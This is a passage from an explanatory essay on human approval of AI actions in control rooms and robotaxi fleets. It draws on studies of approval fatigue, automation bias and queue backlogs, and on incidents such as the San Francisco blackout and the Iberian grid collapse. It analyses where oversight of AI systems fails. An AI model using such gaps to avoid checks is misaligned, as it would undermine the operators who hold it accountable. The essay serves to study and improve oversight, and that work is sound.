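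Other research suggests why people approve so many requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of the requests, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user had approved a request that showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

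Control-room operators should have advantages over these users. They know the equipment, they would probably receive fewer requests, and their employer can forbid them to turn the requests off. But a dispatcher whose tool makes a recommendation every minute would still receive more than 50 requests in the first hour.

### Two hundred proposals in one shift

An invented example shows how these rates combine. Suppose an AI submits 200 proposals to a grid operator during a 12-hour shift, and 1% of them are wrong. The operator detects 70% of the wrong proposals and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones. The second column of figures shows the results if the AI's error rate falls to 0.1% while the operator's two rates stay the same.

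| Average per shift | 1% of proposals wrong | 0.1% of proposals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong proposals caught | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Wrong proposals missed | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 9.9 | 10 |
| Rejections that are right | 1 in 8 | 1 in 72 |
| Time available per proposal | 3.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

With the original AI, the operator stops most of the wrong proposals but lets through about three every five shifts. For each one they catch, they reject about seven sound ones. In total, the operator makes 10.5 wrong decisions per shift, whereas someone who approved everything would make two. The approval step is worth having only if carrying out a wrong proposal does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. On a power grid that may well be true, since a bad switching plan could black out a town, while a needless rejection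 might only waste some money.

The 3.6 minutes are a maximum, available only if the operator takes no breaks, answers no telephone calls and never faces a queue of waiting requests. Rejections also take time, because someone then has to find another remedy for the overload. If each of the 11 or so rejections took 30 minutes, the limit that Belgian operators aim for when searching for a switching plan, that would take up more than five and a half hours of the shift and leave less than two minutes to review each proposal.

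Operators have a reason to accept a doubtful plan if correcting it takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. It was no more common under time pressure, but it seemed to be more severe, with people's answers moving closer to the AI's wrong ones. There were few such cases, so the study could have missed an effect on frequency.

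The grid becomes safer when the AI improves tenfold. Even if the operator stopped catching anything, only 0.2 wrong proposals per shift would get through, compared with 0.6 before the improvement. But the operator now sees a wrong proposal only about once every five shifts and rejects about 71 sound proposals for each wrong one they catch. For these rejections to be worthwhile, a wrong proposal would have to do about 71 times as much harm as a needless rejection. An operator who learns that nearly all of their objections were mistaken will probably object less, and the prevalence effect suggests that their detection rate would then fall below 70%. The errors that remain in a better AI may also be harder to spot.

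Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects complete deference, which here would mean approving every proposal. The argument for complete deference is that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own judgement will make you wrong more often. Lange argues that people should still hold back if the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved itself, if the AI shows a pattern of errors, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence that the AI probably didn't consider. The TenneT operator who found the undeclared 70 megawatts had such evidence. An operator who rejects a plan on such grounds is much more likely to be right than one who rejects it because it looks unusual.

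### When human review did reduce errors

Most participants in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end of their session. Half of the 88 students had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Only two of these 44 accepted the wrong one at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The researchers had warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail had an effect beyond that of the warning. Students who had seen the early failure slowly regained much of their trust in the aid, but they still opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group.

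This qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training does not prevent automation bias, but the benefit may be limited to the type of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience an aid that failed to raise an alarm. These participants later missed fewer problems that the aid had not flagged, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. Three quarters of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. A grid operator who has experienced an alarm failure may be no better prepared for a wrong switching plan presented with confidence.

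Feedback can also counteract the effect of rarity. In a second study, Epping and colleagues had 290 people on a medical labelling platform classify cells, 20% of which were cancerous. The researchers mixed in practice images and told people whether they had classified those correctly. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the real images when half of the practice images showed cancerous cells than when only 20% did, but they also raised more false alarms. A control room could try something similar by planting wrong proposals among the real ones, but it would have to accept more needless rejections.

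The clearest success for approving each action comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one part of this study, 34 people without a software background had to allow or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant handling a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. Their false-alarm rate of about 6% was close to the invented operator's, but their detection rate was somewhat lower.

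These participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, but under much more favourable conditions. They had only 18 decisions to make and no other work to do. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The participants spent about eight seconds on each action, so long deliberation doesn't explain the result.

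The approvers caught some actions much more often than others. Twenty-seven of the 34 refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only four stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight. The user had requested neither action, but the call looked helpful and probably would have done little harm.

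## Does approval move the loss of understanding somewhere else?

An operator could correctly judge all 200 proposals in a shift and still not know why the AI made them, how far they had changed the grid or whom to ask about them. The approval step would have worked as a filter, but the operator, who would still be responsible for the result, would understand the work less well than someone who had planned it. Some of the missing understanding would lie in forecasts and settings the operator never sees, some would lie with people outside the control room, and some might be lost between one approval and the next.

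Field studies and inquiries have documented hidden inputs, absent experts and misplaced blame in infrastructure, but none measured the effect of an approval step for AI. The idea that operators would lose track of a series of approvals is an inference from how they work now.

### The reasons behind a proposal

In the composite case from the grid control room, the operator sees a coupler to open, a line to move and a plant to turn down by 30 megawatts. The screen might not show that the wind is forecast to pick up at three, that an engineer has set the AI to prefer switching over redispatch, or that the software discarded a more expensive plan that left more spare capacity. An N-1 study can confirm that the plan works if the forecast is right, but it can't show whether the more expensive plan would be wiser with a storm on the way.

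Koster saw a version of this problem at TenneT. The forecasts there don't show why a line will be overloaded, so operators piece together an explanation from the weather, planned maintenance and changes in demand. Data also passes through several programs before it reaches them, and GridOptions works from a forecast that another program made. Each layer saves work but makes it harder for operators to see the details they often need to check the result.

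GridOptions leaves more of the thinking to operators than an approval step would. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded three senior operators at TenneT as they used it. The operators began by choosing the day and the version of the forecast data, the one action that determines what every later screen shows. They then found the congested hours, looked at which lines were overloaded and by how much, compared the strategies and picked one. If GridOptions instead presented a single proposal for approval, it would make most of those choices before the operator saw anything.

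All eight of TenneT's senior operators took part in the wider evaluation. They completed every task, though some needed help, and the three the researchers recorded reported almost no workload. But the test included no case in which the AI gave poor advice, so it can't show whether operators would notice a bad forecast behind a good-looking strategy.

Rail dispatchers see even less of the reasoning. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes software that takes a snapshot of the traffic and spends up to 60 seconds looking for the plan with the least total delay at passenger and freight customers' stops, taking train priorities into account. The software uses a plan only if it can prove the result is within 10% of the best possible. The dispatcher then sees which trains the recommendation concerns, where, and how much time is left to act.

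The company chose this method partly because it is hard to explain why a machine-learning system reaches a particular answer, and DB InfraGO has to show that it doesn't favour one train company over another. The proof is useful for that purpose, but less so for a dispatcher who wants to know why a punctual train should wait for a late one to overtake, since the reason may be a delay that the software predicts 15 minutes later at another station. The company plans to show the effects of each change on the dispatcher's main screen, which should help.

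Operators have always relied on other people's forecasts, so not all of this loss is new. But a person who makes the plan still has to decide what to aim for and which options to give up, and an approver may not know that anyone made those decisions.

### A series of sensible approvals

Suppose the nearby plant can reduce its output by 100 megawatts before it has to shut down. At two o'clock the operator approves the first reduction of 30 megawatts. The AI proposes another 30 at half past three and another 30 at five. Each proposal relieves an overload and passes the N-1 study, so the operator is right to approve it. By evening the plant can reduce its output by only 10 more megawatts. If the storm then takes out a line and the operator needs a reduction of 50, the plant can no longer provide it.

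None of the three proposals was wrong, so catching every wrong proposal would not have prevented this. The approval screen makes the problem easy to miss because it compares the grid after the change with the grid just before it, and nothing prompts the operator to compare the grid at five o'clock with the grid at two. Someone who had telephoned the plant three times would probably have started to see it as a reserve that was running out.

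The operators Koster observed treated each problem as an "open case" and kept track of it, usually in their heads and sometimes on a notepad, until they had resolved it. They also connected each case with others nearby, with maintenance and with regional patterns. An approval step could weaken this habit, because a proposal looks finished once the operator has accepted it and the next one is waiting. Shift handovers would also suffer if the outgoing operator could list the accepted proposals but not explain how they were connected.

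Designers at TenneT have recognised part of the difficulty. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) divide the work into three periods. A day ahead, forecasts are too uncertain for operators to commit to a plan, so they explore several possible situations. During the day, they prepare a set of plans that they can carry out in stages. In real time, they need one plan quickly. The researchers say the screen design still has to provide continuity between these periods and manage the many reports that repeated calculations produce.

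In the researchers' scenario for planning during the day, the operator adopts a set of plans. The AI reruns its calculations with each new forecast and alerts the operator if conditions move outside the plan's limits. This would catch some dangerous sequences, but the software would be tracking conditions for the operator, who might learn about a drift only when it reached a limit. The researchers have not tested this design in live operation.

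Rail dispatching could have a similar problem. According to Zieger and Richta, a solution for the next 20 minutes is often enough, because too much changes after that. The software also calculates a plan for each area of the network separately and exchanges results between areas, and it may need several runs before neighbouring plans fit together. A dispatcher could therefore accept a sensible recommendation and get different advice a few minutes later. Zieger and Richta don't report that dispatchers lose track of the traffic as a result, and nobody seems to have checked. A simple test would be to ask operators at the end of a shift how the system has changed since the start and which options they have used up.

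### Experts who are not in the control room

At two in the morning, the AI proposes opening the same coupler again, although the line is at only 85% of its limit. The supplier may have retrained the software on Tuesday, a modeller may have made it more cautious, or a day-ahead planner may have entered an outage that the maintenance crew later cancelled. Each of these people could explain the proposal in a minute, but they are all asleep, so the operator has to accept or reject it without an explanation.

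A failure at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, shows what can happen when the people who understand a system are elsewhere. On 28 August 2023, its automatic flight-planning system shut down while processing a flight plan. The system was conventional software, and nobody was approving its decisions. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, published the official inquiry's findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

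The Independent reported that a junior engineer was on site and a more experienced one was on call, although it was one of the busiest days of the year. The junior engineer began checks at once. The on-call engineer heard about the failure 34 minutes later, and then had trouble logging in remotely. According to The Independent's account of the inquiry's earlier findings, a more senior engineer didn't recognise the fault message. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had a "unique level of knowledge" of the system, but NATS didn't ask it for help for more than four hours.

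The failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys. Grampian Online's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* reports that the inquiry put the cost to passengers and the industry at up to £100 million. The inquiry advised NATS to consider having an experienced engineer on site at busy times, but acknowledged that this would be expensive. A grid company that adds AI faces a similar choice between paying for a modeller to be there at night and accepting that the approver may have nobody to ask.

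Control room staff also build up their own knowledge of the tools they use. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, report on observations in two British air traffic operations rooms and discussions with 12 controllers. Controllers there work in "watches", groups that share the same shifts, and tell each other where a tool is weak. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged were never conflicts, so controllers had to learn to weed them out. Another, who thought a tool was right about 90% of the time, knew which situations called for caution from having "been caught out here before".

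In a later report on this work, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) add that controllers check one tool against another when in doubt and are trained never to rely on tools alone. The controllers have a good mental model of the automation and maintain it together. But that model covers only tools that point out conflicts. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no system in operation automates controllers' decisions, and current tools don't suggest what to do. An AI whose recommendations controllers accept or reject is still only a possibility.

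It isn't clear whether a watch could learn the weak spots of such an AI as well. If the supplier retrains it every few months, the controllers' shared experience may be out of date before it spreads through the watch. The supplier's engineers would then be the ones who know what changed. Procter and Rouncefield recommend training controllers in an AI's strengths and limits and monitoring the AI continuously. They also want designers to consider how the AI will affect teamwork. An approval screen for one person can easily disturb that teamwork.

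DB InfraGO's plans show how that could happen. At present, a dispatcher who agrees with a recommendation telephones the signal setter, who is responsible for safe train movements in a smaller area. Zieger and Richta say that these calls take so much effort that staff don't carry out some recommendations when traffic is most difficult. In the planned system, the dispatcher clicks to accept a recommendation, which then appears on the signal setter's screen. The signal setter accepts or rejects it, and the two talk only if they disagree.

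This adds a second approval and saves time when both people are busy. It also removes a conversation in which the signal setter might have mentioned a slow freight train or a platform full of passengers. The signal setter can still reject the recommendation based on local knowledge, but they first have to realise that it matters. Zieger and Richta describe the design but not its results, so this loss of local knowledge is only a possibility, to be checked when the system goes into use.

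Interviews in the energy sector also suggest that operators need support behind them. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a student thesis, concludes that training operators will do little good until their company is able to absorb the new knowledge. The thesis is weak evidence on its own because it draws on only three interviews, two of them with energy practitioners.

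### Who answers for the approval?

Suppose the operator approves the afternoon's proposal, but the forecast had the wrong output for a power plant, and part of a town loses power. The log records the operator's name beside "approved", but it may not record who supplied the forecast, who set the AI's priorities or who decided that one person could review a proposal every few minutes.

Madeleine Clare Elish studied how people assign blame for accidents with automated systems. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares an operator in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator acts as a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame as the nearest person, even with little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation.

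One of Elish's main cases is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance work accidentally cut off cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed open, and water drained from the reactor. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water and turned off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

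Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made it worse, but points out that other people designed the control room, put off repairs to a pipe that had been clogging for weeks, and told workers to cut corners in testing. The presidential commission also described these wider problems, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

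Three Mile Island is a documented case of misplaced blame in infrastructure, but the blame did not result from an approval step. The operators there overrode an automatic safety system, whereas an approver lets the automation go ahead. An approver could be even more exposed to blame, since the company would have a record of their agreement.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can put frontline staff in this position. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and compared the oversight they require with research on what people can do. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide that oversight, because they follow wrong advice and often make the result worse when they override an algorithm.

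Green then argues that if human oversight doesn't catch the errors, a rule requiring it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. The agency and the supplier can "have it both ways", praising the algorithm for being better than people while pointing to the person who checks it. If something goes wrong, they can blame that person. In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

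Green thinks that even oversight that worked would take some responsibility away from the leaders who chose the system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take up this argument in *Humanwashing* and say that the phrase "human in the loop" can hide what the person actually does. Their paper contains no new data.

Green's evidence comes from courts, police and welfare offices, so the claim that approval rules legitimise flawed AI in control rooms is an inference. The effect may be smaller there because a grid operator can see within minutes whether a switching plan relieved the line, while a judge may never learn whether a risk score was right. But operators don't get such quick feedback on slow errors, such as the shrinking reserve at the power plant. Regulators can also refuse to treat approval as a substitute for safety. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a risky tool stays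 in the high-risk category whether or not a person approves its output.

Supporters of approval can reply that removing the approver wouldn't make responsibility any clearer. If software acts alone, the grid company, the supplier and the forecaster can all blame each other. A named person at least has the authority to reject an action. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* similarly argues that operating a grid requires responsibility and accountability that only people can reasonably provide today.

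Responsibility can also make people more careful. Koster found that operators at TenneT cross-checked the software's output and their own choice before deciding, and linked this to the responsibility they bear. This is the best field evidence for the reply, although it comes from one small study of operators who make their own decisions. Someone who has to sign for a plan has a good reason to ask where its forecast came from, and a company with fifty such complaints on file will find it harder to say that nobody knew. But responsibility doesn't give approvers more time to check. Koster also found that the checks took a lot of time and mental effort, and that operators concentrated on the most informative numbers when a line was overloaded.

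An approval record that contains only a name and a time mainly helps an investigator find someone to blame. If the company also keeps the forecast, the AI's settings, the discarded plans and the information on the operator's screen, the investigator can trace the mistake to the person or team that made it. An operator could then show that they had made a reasonable decision with bad information.

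Green would place more of the burden on the organisation. Before an agency could use an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works and get approval after public review. If people would have to overrule the algorithm often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A grid company might have to keep some details of its network secret, but it could still test whether its operators recognise bad proposals and publish the results. The evaluation of GridOptions would not provide this evidence, because Viebahn and colleagues gave the operators no bad advice.

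## What new failures can an approval step cause?

An approval step can cause failures that a company could miss if it only tests its operators on bad advice. An operator might give the right answer half an hour late, or spend so much time answering requests that they stop watching the system. The best-documented case comes from San Francisco, where Waymo's driverless taxis waited for human confirmation before crossing junctions with dead traffic lights.

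### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement it published three days after the fire.

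This was selective approval, since the cars sent requests only in situations that were ambiguous to the software. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said that the software may send a request even when it could confidently proceed. The software usually resolves the question itself before a person replies, and a reply takes seconds on average, so the checks cause little delay on an ordinary day.

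Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble crossing them. At about 3 pm Waymo started returning some cars to its depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

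Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic, and more than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) incorrectly reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, using the number of stops as the number of cars.

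*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

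The city acknowledges that its records weren't designed to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that it is hard to separate this effect from that of the blackout. The backlog of requests doesn't explain every blocked road, since firefighters had to move a Waymo at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge. But most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, which fits a backlog that lasted after the company suspended its service.

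Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. It was reasonable for a car to request confirmation at a dead traffic light, but the company hadn't prepared for hundreds of cars doing so on the same evening.

Much of Waymo's solution was to require fewer approvals. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. The company has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo also set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added.

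### How 300 requests pile up

Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received per minute, but an invented example shows how such a backlog forms. Ten reviewers each clear one request a minute. Normally three requests arrive per minute, so the reviewers are idle 70% of the time. If the rate rises to 15 a minute for an hour, the queue grows by five requests every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Delay for a new request |
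|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 50 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 15 minutes |
| 60 (surge ends) | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 80 | 160 | 16 minutes |
| 103 | 0 | None |

When requests fall back to three a minute, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by seven a minute, so they need about 43 minutes to clear it. By then, more than 1,000 requests have waited an average of 15 minutes each, even though every reviewer has worked without a break.

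In this simplified example, no queue would form at nine requests a minute, but at 11 a minute the queue would grow for as long as the surge lasted. Months of quick answers are therefore weak evidence of how reviewers will cope with a surge. Fifteen reviewers could have kept up, but they would be idle 80% of the time on ordinary days. Noticing the surge early would be cheaper. If someone brought the rate back to three a minute after 20 minutes, only 100 requests would be waiting, and the reviewers could clear them in about 14 minutes. Waymo's new alert could help in this way.

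A real queue can be worse than this one because delayed requests may create more problems. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. He also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

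Selective approval is especially prone to surges in requests because one event can make many situations ambiguous at once. A storm, for example, could damage several power lines and make forecasts wrong across the grid. An AI that normally submits two or three doubtful plans per shift might then submit dozens in an hour, while the operator is also dealing with alarms and phone calls.

### Approvals that arrive too late

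Even if the operator eventually answers every request, conditions may change while a request waits. Suppose an AI proposes at 2:00 to move a power line to the other half of a substation. The plan passes its N-1 study, but the operator is busy and doesn't approve it until 2:30. If a neighbouring line failed at 2:20, the switching could now cause an overload, even though the operator correctly judged the plan for the grid as it was at 2:00.

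The software could check the plan again just before carrying it out. Robotaxi companies say their cars do something similar. In its letter, Waymo says its software keeps checking the advice it receives against the car's surroundings. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that Zoox said its cars would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality.

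If the software cancels an approved plan after a second check and doesn't notify the operator, the operator may go on believing that the line has moved, which is a form of mode confusion. Replacing old proposals with new ones can also keep the operator from ever finishing a review, for example if a new version arrives every three minutes and a proper review takes five.

### A blackout in less than 90 seconds

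Some events leave no time for approval. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after voltage rose rapidly. As generators disconnected to avoid damage, the grid lost equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The timings below come from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, on its final report, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises that report.

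| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages began to rise at many points on the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | It lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | It began to lose a further 928 megawatts across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
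| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The remaining direct-current link to France disconnected |

One remedy depended on people, although no AI was waiting for approval. Spanish operators manually connect shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and didn't have time to reconnect them.

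If an AI had proposed connecting more reactors at the moment of the first loss near Granada, an operator who took one minute to review the proposal would have approved it at 12:33:57, 33 seconds after the last link to France disconnected. In the study of email and errands, people spent eight seconds on each of an assistant's actions. Even a review that short would have taken eight of the 19 seconds before the next large loss.

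The expert panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically, but automation is not enough by itself. Automatic schemes in both countries disconnected customers as designed, but engineers had built the schemes mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. The schemes couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. People still have to decide in advance which dangers the automatic equipment should handle, and they can do that without a time limit.

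An approval step would have been more practical earlier that day. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power on the grid oscillated twice, and operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines to damp the oscillations. These measures worked, but they also raised the voltage. An operator reviewing such a plan would have had minutes to check for side effects.

### Watching the queue instead of the system

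Approval requests also take operators' attention away from their other work. An operator under pressure may concentrate on unanswered requests, which offer an obvious next task, rather than on displays that look normal. Managers can make this worse by measuring how quickly staff answer requests.

Waymo's remote staff are an extreme case of operators who handle single requests without seeing the whole situation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They don't continuously monitor any of the cars. They answer one request at a time, and the next may come from a different city. One of them might confirm 30 crossings at dead traffic lights without learning how large the blackout is. Someone else has to track its full extent, and Waymo's decision to add an alert suggests that it had relied on people to notice the surge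 in requests.

The queue in San Francisco also took up the time of the city's emergency dispatchers, some of whom were stuck on hold with Waymo. The dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative acknowledged "a small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The waits on Waymo's hotline show that even a few such instances can occupy dispatchers for a long time. A state law now requires companies to connect emergency workers with a person within 30 seconds.

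Power grid operators can likewise have less time for monitoring when they are busy switching equipment. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage on the morning of the Spanish blackout. EPRI warns that this much switching can impair situation awareness, but the review did not measure what the operators knew. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish electricity companies with a stake in the outcome, paid for the review.

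EPRI also notes that the software operators use to understand the grid typically updates every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can outpace it. Having an AI propose those 100 actions would save operators the work of devising them, but an operator who approved three in five minutes could still be judging the third on grid data from before the first.

### When each side relies on the other

Two checks are safer than one only if each can catch what the other misses. An operator may assume that the software has run all the necessary tests on a plan, while the software's designers leave some out because they expect the operator to run them. For example, the German research system for finding switching plans leaves voltage and stability studies to operators. If an operator assumes the software's approval covers those studies, nobody does them.

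A human approval step can undo a correct decision by the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software then sent remote staff a request to confirm that this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

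The car would have done better to wait. Waymo says its software can reject a person's advice, but the software had sent the request because it needed help with this question, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. Senator Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurances that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The office also says a slow connection may have given the agent outdated information. The NTSB hasn't yet explained the mistake, but its account mentions no change in the bus's signals between the request and the answer, so the agent may have misread the scene.

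Here the person's answer allowed a dangerous action, which approval steps usually exist to stop. The same could happen if a grid AI held back an unusual switching plan and a hurried operator told it to go ahead. An operator who can't tell whether an action is safe needs an option besides yes and no, such as leaving the equipment as it is and getting help.

### How approval gets dropped

People who find approvals too much work can simply remove them, as happened at Google's data centres years before current AI. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed in 2016 to recommend more efficient cooling settings. At first, operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out themselves.

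The operators said they had learned from the system, for example that it was better to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand. By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

Every five minutes, the new system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effect of possible actions and chooses those that should use the least energy while staying within safety limits. The local control system checks the actions against its own limits before carrying them out. If operators had to approve each round, they would make 144 decisions in a 12-hour shift.

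Operators set some of the safety limits and can turn off AI control at any time, which returns the data centre to its ordinary rules. The developers also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. They reported average energy savings of about 30%, but not how often operators intervened or how well operators understood the cooling system after they stopped carrying out the AI's recommendations. One operator described being amazed by how the AI took advantage of winter conditions, so at least that operator kept learning by watching it.

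Swissgrid's tool for activating control energy similarly went from giving advice that operators hardly used to acting as an autopilot. California's SB 833 would have let agencies drop prior approval if it substantially disrupted the AI's operation. Waymo kept its confirmation checks but changed its software so that cars would need fewer of them. In each case, the burden of approval was a reason to let the software do more.

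If operators routinely accept nearly everything, replacing their clicks with firm safety limits and a reliable way back to manual control may make the system safer. The danger is that a company drops the approval step because it is inconvenient and puts nothing in its place. These safeguards take time to design and test, so a company that waits until its operators are overwhelmed may not have them ready.

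### What happens if nobody answers?

Every approval step needs a default for what the system does when no answer comes. The consequences of the obvious default, doing nothing, differ from one system to another.

| System | While the request waits | When waiting becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | The car stands still or pulls over | At once, if it blocks an ambulance |
| Train dispatching | Trains follow the existing plan or stop at signals | When trains with passengers are stuck for a long time |
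| Water pumping | The pump keeps its last setting | When a tank runs empty or overflows |
| Data-centre cooling | Ordinary control rules can take over | If those rules can't keep the servers cool |
| Overloaded power line | The line continues to heat up | Often after minutes, depending on the load and weather |
| Rapid voltage rise | Generators continue to disconnect | Within seconds |

The entries for rail and water are based on how such systems generally work, not on incidents involving AI approvals. They are also simplified. For example, a train stopped in a tunnel is a different problem from one stopped at a platform.

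Cars seem to have the easiest default, which is to stop, but Smith argues that pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, shouldn't count as reaching a safe state. Several robotaxi companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. Yet in San Francisco, some cars stayed at junctions while waiting for staff to answer their requests. A default designed for a broken connection may not apply when the connection works but nobody is free to answer.

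Cars can also block traffic without any backlog of approvals. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars ran out of charge and obstructed streets in San Francisco in July 2026. The company paused its service there in November after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

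A power grid can't be paused while an operator reviews a proposed action. Under management by consent, the AI acts only after the operator approves, and an overloaded line keeps heating up in the meantime. The approval step therefore has a hidden time limit that depends on how long the equipment can withstand the overload.

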